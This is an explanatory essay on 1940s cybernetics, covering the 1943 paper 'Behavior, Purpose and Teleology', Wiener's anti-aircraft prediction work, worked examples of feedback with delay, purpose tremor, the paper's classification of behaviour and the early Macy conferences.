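# How 1940s cybernetics defined purpose by feedback, and what its distinction between active and passive systems did

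## Feedback, teleology and the wartime gun problem

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the United States during the 1940s. One of its founding texts is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They proposed that an observer can study purpose from outside, as behaviour directed toward a goal, and that "teleological" should mean "controlled by negative feedback". Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Bigelow was an engineer who worked with Wiener on a military contract.

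A system works by negative feedback when the remaining gap between its present state and its goal controls what it does next. A thermostat, for example, runs the heating while the room is colder than the setting and stops when the gap closes. The three men called behaviour purposeful only if it was also active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. This excluded the flight of a thrown stone or a soaring bird.

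Scientists from several fields took up the idea at a series of meetings that began in 1945. Philosophers objected that purpose needs beliefs and desires, and researchers who study artificial agents have since defined goal-directedness in their own ways. These groups still disagree about whether the source of a system's energy matters, whether an observer can infer a goal from behaviour, and whether feedback is necessary or sufficient for purpose.

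### Teleology and behaviourism

Teleology is explanation by ends. Someone who says that a woman reached for a glass in order to drink explains the reach by what it was for. Aristotle counted such ends among the causes of things, and later writers called them final causes. The problem is that the drinking comes after the reach, so it cannot have caused the reach, and if the glass slips, she never drinks.

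Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited because its defenders had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. When scientists rejected such causes, they stopped taking purpose seriously too. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to restore the concept of purpose without the backward cause. In one of their examples, a target-seeking torpedo turns its rudder in response to a signal from the target's present position, so the future collision isn't needed to explain the turn. Such a torpedo can be completely deterministic. On their definition, teleology is therefore opposed to non-teleology rather than to determinism, which is compatible with both. They declined to discuss causality in general.

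Their method came from behaviourism, the school of psychology that J. B. Watson and B. F. Skinner made famous. Behaviourists wanted a science of behaviour based on what an observer can detect, without reference to mental states. This makes purpose hard to describe, because we ordinarily state a person's purpose by saying what the person wants, and critics complained that behaviourism could not account for intention. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison says that Wiener accepted the ban on mental states but thought he could still answer this complaint. If an observer sees someone crossing a room make small corrections toward a narrow door, then for Wiener those corrections are the intention to go through it.

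Rosenblueth and colleagues described the method in engineers' terms. The investigator studies what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it. Examining the object's inner structure is a different kind of study, which they called functional.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to these questions through gunnery. By 1940 aeroplanes flew at a significant fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so a gunner had to aim ahead of the plane. A shell from a heavy gun at long range took twenty seconds or more to arrive.

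Wiener (1948) argues in *Cybernetics* that a pilot's path is partly predictable from its own past because he cannot dodge freely. Too sudden a turn knocks him unconscious and may break up the plane. His controls take time to act on the airflow, and even then they change only the plane's acceleration, which must change its velocity and then its position before it helps him evade fire. A man under fire also tends to fly the way he was trained. Wiener set out to find how predictable the path was.

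The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organised research on new weapons for the American government, gave Wiener a contract in December 1940, and he hired Bigelow. Wiener's first idea was an electrical network that would approximate a pure lead, an operation that gives the value a signal will have some seconds later. No stable circuit can do this exactly. He tried approximations on MIT's differential analyzer, a calculating machine, and they predicted well while the course was straight, but at a corner the output overshot enormously. Networks that were more accurate on the straight swung more wildly at the corner. In the final report on the contract, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) describes the whole problem as a compromise between accuracy and stability.

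The second design was statistical. Wiener chose a measure of failure, the mean square of the distance between the predicted and the actual position, and looked for the prediction that made it smallest. For this he needed the autocorrelation of the course. To get the autocorrelation of a series of numbers at a lag of *n*, one multiplies each number by the number *n* places away and averages the products over the whole record. Wiener computed it for the plane's movements from second to second, and from the results he derived eleven weights, *Y*₀ to *Y*₁₀. If *x*(*t*) is one coordinate of the plane at second *t*, the forecast twenty seconds ahead is a weighted sum of the last ten seconds of flight:

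*x*(*t* + 20) ≈ *Y*₀*x*(*t*) + *Y*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *Y*₁₀*x*(*t* − 10)

The rival was the "memory-point" method, which draws a straight line through an earlier position and the present one and prolongs it. With a memory point ten seconds back, the plane has covered *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 10) in ten seconds and should cover twice that in the next twenty:

*x*(*t* + 20) ≈ 3*x*(*t*) − 2*x*(*t* − 10)

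Before he and Wiener had flight records, Bigelow built an apparatus to generate similar data. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made this hard. The control gave the operator a false feel of his own movements, and it set the speed of his spot instead of its position. A recorder traced the distance between the two spots, and a circuit that the two men had adjusted to the statistics of earlier runs predicted how that distance would change. It worked well enough that a visitor who tried it in July 1942 felt it had read his mind, according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering. Warren Weaver, who ran the NDRC's section on gun control, wondered whether it was a useful miracle or a useless one.

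Wiener compared the two methods on flights 303 and 304, which the Army's Antiaircraft Artillery Board had tracked at Camp Davis in North Carolina. He took his weights from flight 303 and counted a forecast as a hit if it fell within 40 yards of the plane. On flight 303, his forecast was the closer of the two at 90 points out of 134, but it scored only 43 hits to the memory point's 41. On flight 304, with the same weights, it lost by 48 to 53. Part of the reason was that he measured failure by mean square error, which falls when an enormous miss becomes a large one, even though a shell that bursts a hundred yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away. In January 1943 he reported on a fuller version that drew on the statistics of both flights and used more than ten seconds of past data. It scored 23 hits to 22 on flight 303 and 49 to 55 on flight 304.

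Wiener concluded that his methods gave no practical improvement, that existing equipment was already much closer to the best obtainable than he had expected, and that the main obstacle was that the plane had twenty seconds in which to change its flight pattern. According to Mindell, Bigelow had reached a similar view by November 1942, after seeing how irregular and non-linear human operators' performance was. The NDRC already had a far simpler predictor from Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories that did nearly as well, and it let Wiener's contract end in January 1943, the month "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appeared.

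### Pilot and gunner as parts of a loop

The wartime work on guns left behind a way of describing people. Most guns of the time had a human pointer, who was part of the aiming system, so nobody could calculate how the system would behave without figures for his performance. The plane had a human component too, its pilot. Wiener writes that designers needed to know the characteristics of such operators in order to "incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control". He also writes that he and Bigelow came to regard feedback as an extremely important factor in voluntary activity.

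Galison (1994) treats this episode as the key to cybernetics. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the article behind the later interview, begins with Wiener's letter of September 1940 offering his services for war research while Britain was under air attack. Galison stresses that the gunner could not question or even see the enemy pilot, and had only the plane's motion to go on. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was a design fault, bad flying or a gust of wind. So Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a servomechanism, a powered machine that uses negative feedback to follow or hold a target value. He then applied the same treatment to the Allied gunner, who also has reaction times and lags, and after that to human intention in general. If Galison is right, the view that purpose is a matter of outward behaviour began with a problem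 in which the gunner could observe only outward behaviour.

The technical record fits this account in part. Najafi and Galison discuss a machine that learned one pilot's habits and could not apply them to another pilot, and Wiener's weights lost their small advantage when he moved them from one flight to the next. But the data came from a cooperative test subject, the man at the wall, and from American test runs at Camp Davis on more or less straight courses. By January 1943 Wiener had given up on predicting deliberate evasion altogether. He wrote to Weaver that, at bombing height, an evading plane's path curves too much while the shell is in the air for prediction to be worth the effort. The idea of a cunning opponent may have mattered a good deal to Wiener's imagination, but it had little to do with the method he finally tested.

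Mindell raises a different objection, that Galison, like the earlier historian Steve Heims, keeps Wiener at the centre and neglects the engineers around him, who had been working on feedback for decades. James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788 used feedback. Between the wars, engineers at Bell Laboratories worked out a theory of negative feedback to keep telephone amplifiers stable, and Harold Hazen at MIT wrote a general theory of servomechanisms. The Sperry Gyroscope Company, which made autopilots and gun directors, had come to see the operators of its equipment as "human servomechanisms". When Wiener suggested in November 1940 that the NDRC apply the theory of electrical networks to servomechanisms, he was unknowingly proposing what Bode had published that year.

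Mindell's evidence shows that engineers had put a human being into a feedback loop before Wiener did, and that they did not need the idea of an inaccessible enemy to do so. His evidence leaves open who first used the loop to explain purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, grants that feedback was old in engineering. He says the new step was to generalise it to animals and people, and he gives much of the credit for this to the physiologist Rosenblueth.

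### Negative feedback and what delay does to it

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, a device returns some of its output to its input. If the returned signal has the same sign as the original, the feedback is positive, and it adds to the original signal without correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues adopted the narrower sense, in which the error controls the device and the correction opposes the error.

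Wiener illustrates feedback with a ship's steering engine. When the helmsman turns the wheel, the difference between the wheel's angle and the tiller's opens a steam valve, and the steam pushes the tiller toward the wheel's angle. The tiller shuts the valve as it reaches that angle. Friction on the tiller is a disturbance, an outside influence that would move the controlled quantity if the system did nothing. When friction holds the tiller back, the difference in angle stays larger, so the valve admits more steam and the push increases. The engine therefore performs almost equally well under light and heavy loads. But if the correction is too abrupt and comes too late, the rudder overshoots, the opposite correction overshoots further, and the mechanism swings back and forth, which engineers call hunting, until it breaks down.

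A few lines of arithmetic show how delay causes it. Let *e*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, and let the system correct a multiple *k* of the error at each step. If it acts on the present error, then

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *e*(*t*)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks for any *k* between 0 and 2. At *k* = 0.5 it halves with each step, and at *k* = 1 it vanishes in one step. At *k* = 1.5 the system overshoots each time, landing half as far away on the other side, but it still settles.

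Now let news of the error arrive one step late. The system corrects the error it had a moment ago:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t* − 1)

Start with an error of 1 at two successive steps and follow three values of *k*:

| Step | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −1 | −1.16 |
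| 5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 9 | 0.02 | −1 | −2.55 |

The largest *k* for which the error dies away without crossing zero is 0.25. Between 0.25 and 1, the error swings from side to side as it fades. With *k* = 1, which was the perfect setting without delay, the system never settles. The error is zero at step 2, but the system is still responding to the error of 1 from step 1, so the error goes to −1, and the pattern repeats every six steps. With *k* = 1.2, each swing is larger than the last. One step of delay has halved the usable range of *k*.

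Whether a swing dies out or grows depends on the loop gain, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the feedback circuit divided by its size at the start. In a swing that repeats every six steps, for example, the feedback arrives one step late. The corrections then add up to a change of state, which at this period delays the wave by two more steps without altering its height. The total delay is three steps, half the period, so a correction that should oppose the swing arrives when the swing has reversed and pushes the same way. The disturbance returns at *k* times its original size, so the loop gain at this period is *k*. The swing shrinks on every trip if *k* is below one, persists if *k* is one, and grows if *k* is above one.

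Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies. They imagined a machine that steers toward a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and misses the light in wider and wider swings.

### Purpose tremor and the cerebellum

If voluntary movement works by feedback, it should fail in the same ways that feedback fails. Wiener gives the example of someone who decides to pick up a pencil without knowing which muscles to contract. The movement proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up" decreases at each stage. This requires the nervous system to receive continual information about the remaining gap, partly from the eyes but mostly from the body's sense of its own position. When syphilis of the spinal cord destroys that sense, and sight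 does not make up for it, the patient lacks the feedback needed to pick up the pencil.

Wiener and Bigelow wondered about the opposite fault, and asked Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which a patient who tries to pick up something like a pencil overshoots and goes into an oscillation he cannot control. Rosenblueth replied at once that there was. Physicians knew it as purpose tremor and often found it together with injury to the cerebellum, the part of the brain at the back of the skull. The 1943 paper describes a patient who shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest. When he lifts a glass of water from the table toward his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets nearer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness to an undamped machine so vivid that they suggested the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful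 movement.

Wiener called the tremor a most significant confirmation. It is some evidence, since he and Bigelow derived the symptom from the engineering before they knew that it existed, and Rosenblueth could have told them that no such patient had ever been seen. But it supports the claim that feedback guides this sort of movement much better than it supports the claim about the cerebellum, because different faults can cause the same tremor. In the loop above, with one step of delay, raising *k* from a healthy 0.5 to 1.2 makes the swings grow. With *k* = 1.2 and no delay, the loop settles almost at once, but adding a step of delay produces the same growing swing. An observer who sees only the tremor therefore cannot tell whether the injury made the corrections too strong or too late.

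A nervous system could compensate for delayed feedback by estimating the present error from earlier ones, and an injury to whatever makes the estimate would expose it to the delay again. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not raise this possibility for the cerebellum, but many later physiologists have given it a predictive role of roughly this kind. This view still links the tremor to delayed feedback but changes the cerebellum's role in the loop. Wiener and Rosenblueth regarded the paper as a programme for a large body of experiments still to come.

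## The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" consists of definitions, each narrower than the last, with a few examples of each and short arguments where readers were likely to object. It reports no experiment. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to define and classify behaviour as an outside observer would, and to show that science needs the concept of purpose.

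### Input, output and what the method leaves out

The investigator begins by treating an object as separate from its surroundings. Output is any change the object produces in those surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object in any way. The behaviouristic method examines the output and how it depends on the input, and leaves the object's inner structure to functional analysis.

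A behaviouristic study of an automatic door would show that it opens when someone comes within two metres and closes when they have gone. A functional study would identify the sensor and motor under its cover. The behaviouristic study alone could not distinguish this door from one operated by a hidden porter, but Rosenblueth and colleagues do not consider this a defect. If the parts don't matter, an investigator can compare a cat with a torpedo, since both have inputs and outputs even though they share almost no parts. De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, points out that the scheme applies to any object, natural or artificial, hardware or software, individual or collective.

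Rosenblueth and colleagues reintroduced purpose using much the same restraint that behaviourist psychologists had used to exclude it. Ernst von Glasersfeld recalls in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) that the behaviourists treated "intention" and "purpose" as dirty words.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. A stone rolling downhill and a falling leaf both behave by this definition. The paper acknowledges that the word is too broad to be useful on its own and narrows it with adjectives.

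### The tree of behaviours

Their classification divides behaviour in two, then divides one of the halves in two, and so on. With their own examples attached, it looks like this:

- **Behaviour**
  - **Passive**: a thrown object, a soaring bird
  - **Active**
    - **Random**, or purposeless
    - **Purposeful**
      - **Non-feedback**, or non-teleological: a snake's strike at a frog
      - **Feedback**, or teleological
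        - **Non-predictive**: an amoeba moving toward a source, a bloodhound on a trail
        - **Predictive**
          - *First order*: a cat chasing a mouse
          - *Second order*: throwing a stone at a moving target
          - *Higher orders*: shooting with a sling or a bow

The top division separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the output energy in the reaction under study. The object may have stored that energy from an earlier input, as long as the input doesn't power the output directly. A torpedo, for example, runs on a battery charged in port, and a signal from the target may turn its rudder but doesn't drive its propeller. Behaviour is passive if all the output energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring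 bird does. The labels apply to a particular reaction, so the same gull is active while it flaps and passive while it soars.

The only reason Rosenblueth and colleagues give for starting with energy is that it provides a basis for classification. This was an odd choice for a paper about signals. Warren McCulloch, who later chaired the cyberneticians' meetings, recalls in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the problem had already become one of signals in closed paths, to which energy was "immaterial".

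### Goals, and machines that have none

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. The torpedo's goal, contact with a ship, is a correlation in space. A trumpeter who comes in on the conductor's beat achieves a correlation in time. Active behaviour that an observer does not interpret in this way is purposeless, or random.

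This wording suits pursuit better than regulation. A thermostat has no end point and holds a temperature for as long as it runs, so anyone who wants to call it purposeful must stretch "final condition" to cover a state that the system keeps restoring. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor called the paper "highly original and provocative" and then attacked it at length. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), list "correlation" and "final condition" among his targets and add that he seems to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper.

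The definition does exclude a good deal. Some people held that all machines are purposeful, since somebody builds every machine for something. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this view untenable and give three counterexamples:

- A roulette wheel is a machine that its designers intended to be purposeless.
- A clock has a designer with a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but there is no specific final condition toward which it moves.
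- A gun may serve a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs, because someone can deliberately fire it at random.

In each case the purpose belongs to a person who made or uses the machine. The target-seeking torpedo is different because it aims itself. Even if the crew that launched it forgot about it, it would still turn when its target turned. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" specifically for them.

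Whether an object has a purpose therefore depends on where the investigator draws its boundary. A gun alone has no purpose in the 1943 sense, but a gun together with its pointer and tracking equipment, which Wiener and Bigelow had been studying, would qualify because it includes its own aiming. The method doesn't settle which of these is the right object, since it applies to "any object" that someone has separated from its surroundings.

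### The glass of water

The definition's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", because almost anything may be interpreted as directed at a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that a reader might think the phrase too vague to be useful, but they defend it with an argument about voluntary action.

When someone decides to lift a glass of water to her mouth, she selects a purpose, and the movements follow automatically. Like the person who picks up Wiener's pencil, she does not command particular muscles to contract. In the paper's phrase, she merely "trips" the purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

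The 1943 paper offers one piece of evidence from the laboratory. Physiologists of the time could make a limb move by stimulating the motor regions of the brain's cortex, but they had largely failed to explain voluntary activity. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that this is because the electrode triggers output pathways without triggering a purpose, so the resulting movement is not voluntary.

The everyday observation is hard to deny. It holds even when people do select a movement, as a patient does when a physiotherapist asks him to tighten one muscle in his thigh, because tightening the muscle is then his purpose and he still has no idea which nerve fibres to fire. The laboratory evidence is much weaker. An electrode excites many cells at once in a pattern that the brain never produces by itself, and this alone could explain why the result does not resemble a voluntary act. The failure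 is compatible with a separate purpose upstream of the motor pathways, but it does not show that there is one.

The argument also may not belong in this paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues promise to study objects from outside and ignore their inner organisation, but they then base the concept of purpose on awareness of voluntary activity and on what happens in the cortex. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, a commentary on the paper, identifies this as a shift from observing behaviour to explaining function, which seems right.

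The best defence is that the glass of water only serves to show that the definition picks out something real in at least one familiar case, and is not part of the definition itself. When an onlooker says that the woman is reaching for the glass in order to drink, a fact about her makes the onlooker right or wrong, so interpretations of behaviour are not all arbitrary. An observer can then interpret other objects from outside with some confidence that the practice makes sense.

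This defence works well for people and perhaps for cats, but less well for the torpedo, which has no awareness and has never selected anything. If an interpretation of the torpedo can be right or wrong, something other than voluntary activity must make it so.

An experiment that von Glasersfeld takes from Gerd Sommerhoff shows how an observer might make the argument from outside. A rat learns its way through a maze to a box of food. The experimenter then floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, and the rat swims to the food. Its swimming strokes have little in common with the steps it learned, so a list of learned movements cannot explain its behaviour. Sommerhoff concluded that anyone who lists an animal's responses in different experimental situations is listing goals rather than movements. As in the example of the glass, the goal stays fixed while the movements vary. Here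 the observer finds this by changing the conditions and watching, without asking the rat or looking into its brain, and a torpedo could pass the same kind of test.

After giving examples involving a glass of water and machines, Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1943 called their definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". In the scientific language of the day, a concept had operational meaning if it came with a procedure for deciding when it applied, so they were conceding that theirs had none. They kept the concept because they found it useful, and looked for precision in the finer divisions of their classification of behaviour.

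### Feedback

Purposeful behaviour is teleological, in the 1943 sense, if the error of the reaction controls it. The error is the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". In non-feedback behaviour, no signal from the goal changes what the object does once it is under way. An engineer could set a machine to strike a lamp, for instance, although the machine cannot sense light. The snake's strike at a frog is over too quickly for its eyes to correct it. (Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which makes this class an awkward one.)

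Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow note that behaviour guided by continuous feedback is more effective than behaviour without it, particularly when the goal moves. It characteristically fails by oscillating more and more widely, which they compare with the tremor of a patient with a cerebellar disorder.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims that restricting "teleological" to purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback makes the term more precise. It does, but only once an observer has chosen a final state from which to measure the error. Suppose the observer guesses that a torpedo is after a particular ship. The error is then the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship. If the torpedo turns to shrink that angle each time the ship turns, its behaviour supports the guess. If it holds its course whatever the ship does, the guess was wrong. Feedback therefore lets the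 observer test a proposed goal but doesn't supply one, and the word "interpreted" appears in the definition of error just as it did in the definition of purpose.

### Prediction

Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where the goal will be. A cat chasing a running mouse, for example, heads for a point in front of the mouse. An amoeba, by contrast, follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source.

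A small calculation shows what the cat gains. Let the mouse run along a wall at 3 metres per second, and let the cat, which runs at 5, start 4 metres out from the wall, directly opposite the mouse. If the cat runs straight to the meeting point and arrives after *t* seconds, its path is the long side of a right-angled triangle:

(5*t*)² = 4² + (3*t*)²

so *t* = 1, and the cat catches the mouse after one second. Now let the cat run at every instant toward the place where the mouse is at that instant. Call the distance between them *r*, the mouse's lead along the wall *p*, and the angle between the cat's heading and the wall *θ*. Then *r* changes at a rate of 3 cos *θ* − 5, and *p* at a rate of 3 − 5 cos *θ*. In the sum 5*r* + 3*p* the cosines cancel:

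5(3 cos *θ* − 5) + 3(3 − 5 cos *θ*) = −16

The sum starts at 20, because *r* is 4 and *p* is 0, and it must be zero when the cat reaches the mouse. It falls by 16 per second, so this takes 1.25 seconds. Both cats are under feedback control and catch the mouse, but the one that doesn't predict runs a curved path a quarter longer than the other cat's.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then grade prediction by order. The cat predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. By the same count, the anti-aircraft problem is also second-order, since it involves the paths of the plane and the shell. Rosenblueth and colleagues class shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow as higher-order still, but they don't say what the additional predictions are or give a general rule for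 counting them. De Florio's rule, which counts the "context figures" in the predictive model, is his own interpretation.

An object's ability to predict depends partly on its senses, because it must discriminate at least two coordinates, time and one dimension of space. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it only spatial information, the distance indicated by the strength of the scent. Hearing locates things better, and sight better still, so both permit more effective prediction. The object must also be able to interpret what it senses. To follow a moving light predictively, a machine needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret what the cell registers.

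From this they conjectured that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably does not permit predictions of the third or fourth order, whereas human beings may be capable of quite high orders, and that this may be one source of the gap between human behaviour and that of other mammals. They had no experiments to support it. The conjecture also explains a difference in behaviour by a difference in inner organisation, which is a functional explanation by their own standards. Still, it shows how they hoped to use the lower branches of the tree, where the orders of prediction would give experimenters a systematic series of increasingly hard tests to set an animal.

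### How seriously to take the tree

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that each division picks out one feature "arbitrarily", because they find it interesting, and leaves an "amorphous remainder". These remainders include passive behaviour, which is any behaviour that is not active, and random behaviour, which is any active behaviour that nobody interprets as purposeful. The authors also admit that the criteria are of different kinds. The first concerns energy, the second an observer's interpretation, and the later ones the flow of signals and the extrapolation of a path.

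Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow named several other ways to classify behaviour. One could separate linear behaviour, in which output is proportional to input, from non-linear behaviour, or continuous behaviour from discontinuous. One could also sort objects by their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which they can move. The three men preferred their own classification because it singles out predictive behaviour, emphasises purpose and teleology, and shows that the same kind of analysis applies to both machines and living things.

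The branches of the classification are not equally important to the theory. The definition of negative feedback does not depend on where the energy comes from, so removing the division between active and passive would leave that definition unchanged, although more things would then count as purposeful. Removing the goal would do far more damage, because negative feedback requires an error, and there can be no error without a goal.

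### Teleology without final causes

Teleology was in disrepute, as Rosenblueth and colleagues complained, and it remained so after their paper. Von Glasersfeld quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who in 1965 described the belief that future events are active agents in their own realisation as "a species of superstition". Gaian Systems quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who said in 1976 that final causes had been a mystery since Aristotle and that the 1943 paper was the solution.

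The solution is that the torpedo's signal comes from the ship's present position. The collision appears only in the observer's description, as the final state from which the observer measures the error. A torpedo that misses can still be described as directed at the ship, because each turn it made responded to a real error at the time.

Determinism doesn't rule out purpose either. A torpedo with its rudder locked and one that seeks its target obey the same physical laws, and they differ only in whether an error in course affects the rudder.

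Rosenblueth and colleagues go further and claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They write that causality is a one-way and relatively irreversible functional relationship, whereas teleology concerns behaviour, and that the two concepts share only a time axis. This seems to claim too much. To say that the error controls the rudder is to say that changing the error would change the rudder, which is a causal claim. It remains a causal claim even if an observer can establish it from outside, by moving the target and watching the rudder.

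A more modest version of the claim survives this objection. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*, Gary Cziko writes that purposeful behaviour involves present causes with present effects, and that the causation runs in a circle. The torpedo's heading affects the error, which in turn affects the heading. By 1948 Wiener himself had similarly described some of the most characteristic activities of the nervous system as circular processes, which pass out through the muscles and come back in through the sense organs. Like the 1943 paper, this account does without final causes, but it no longer has to exclude ordinary causes as well.

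### One analysis for machines and organisms

The definition was meant to let scientists study machines and living things in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, however complex the behaviour, and that only narrow classes belong to one or the other. For example, no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels. They reject the idea that designers of machines merely imitate organisms, pointing out that no animal is known to generate short radio waves and asking the reader to imagine the result if engineers had copied nature and given locomotives legs and feet. Machines and animals sometimes behave alike because animals already show many varieties of all the possible modes of behaviour, so a new machine is likely to overlap with some of them.

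The paper describes large structural differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist mainly of colloids, with large and complex protein molecules, while machines are chiefly metal. Electric machines conduct by electrons and organisms usually by ions. Machines achieve their range by doing one thing very fast, at a million cycles per second or more. The fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses per second, but organisms make up for this by doing many things at once. A television receiver of the time built its picture by scanning one point at a time, at about 20 million signals per second. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a retina with a single cone, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working together. An engineer who wanted to build a robot that behaved like an animal would not, in 1943, have tried to make it out of protein.

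These contrasts explain why Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow emphasised behaviour so strongly. If a comparison of a cat and a torpedo had to start with their materials and circuits, it would go no further. The three left open whether scientists should always study machines and organisms by the same methods. They wrote that this may depend on whether one group has a qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacks, and that none had appeared so far.

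Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the point in 1950 with an example that Cziko quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls was steering. For an observer at the roadside, it makes no difference as long as the car's turns depend on the man's position in the same way. The observer could tell the two apart only by looking inside the car or by finding a situation in which a driver would behave differently from the mechanism.

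## Purpose as a property of closed circuits

During the ten years after 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener, Bigelow and the scientists who joined them looked inside the machines and organisms that the paper had classified from outside. They asked how a system must be organised to have a goal, and they usually answered that it needs a closed circuit, a path by which the effects of one action return to influence the next. If they were right, purpose is a property of how a system's parts are connected, and finding it requires tracing those connections.

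### From "teleology" to "cybernetics"

Rosenblueth first presented the ideas of the 1943 paper in May 1942, at a meeting on inhibition in the brain. His audience included McCulloch and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. In *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷* ("Changes in Wiener's conception of 'cybernetics'"), the historian Mai Sugimoto uses letters and conference records to trace what Wiener later did with these ideas.

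In December 1944 Wiener, Howard Aiken and John von Neumann invited a small group to Princeton. Aiken had built one of the first large automatic calculators at Harvard, and von Neumann, a mathematician, was helping to design faster ones. In one letter they mentioned a tentative proposal to call the group the Teleological Society. They defined teleology as the study of purpose in conduct, and predicted that members would mostly study how people and animals realise purposes and how mechanical and electrical devices can imitate those purposes.

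The meeting took place on 6 and 7 January 1945 and had less to do with purpose than the name suggested. Von Neumann spoke about computers, Wiener about communication engineering, and McCulloch and the neuroanatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó about the brain. Von Neumann then divided the future work into four topics: prediction and filtering, fast computing for statistics, fast computing for differential equations, and neurology. Wiener complained that nobody had been assigned to turn a computing machine into a control machine. He wanted to convert counted numbers into the movement of a shaft, then report that movement back to the machine as feedback. The society never met again. Sugimoto attributes this to von Neumann turning down a post at MIT, while Bigelow later blamed a clash of personalities.

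A series of ten conferences took its place. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held the first in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946, and McCulloch chaired all ten. In *The Colloquy of Living Things*, he recalls that they dealt with processes that depend on "some circularity in the passage of the information". He also recalls that the first five meetings were unpublishable because of the language distinguished academics used to attack each other, and that he saw several members leave in tears.

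Sugimoto finds that Wiener's main concept changed from negative feedback in 1943 to control in 1944, as he worked with von Neumann, and then to communication by the first Macy conference. Wiener told that conference that the new automatic machines, such as those that aimed anti-aircraft guns, had sense organs connected to the machine's centre by a communication channel. He concluded that control engineering is essentially communication engineering and that its basic concept is the message. As a unifying concept, communication had the obvious advantage of covering von Neumann's calculators, which feedback left out, as well as thermostats and tremors, because all of them involve messages.

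Sugimoto dates the first Macy conference to March 1945, but the manuscript she cites is from 1946, so the last step came a year later than in her chronology. She also notes that Wiener had already described control signals as messages in a secret report of February 1942, which only a few dozen people could read. The letters and minutes therefore show a change in what Wiener emphasised to his colleagues, but he may have held the broader view all along.

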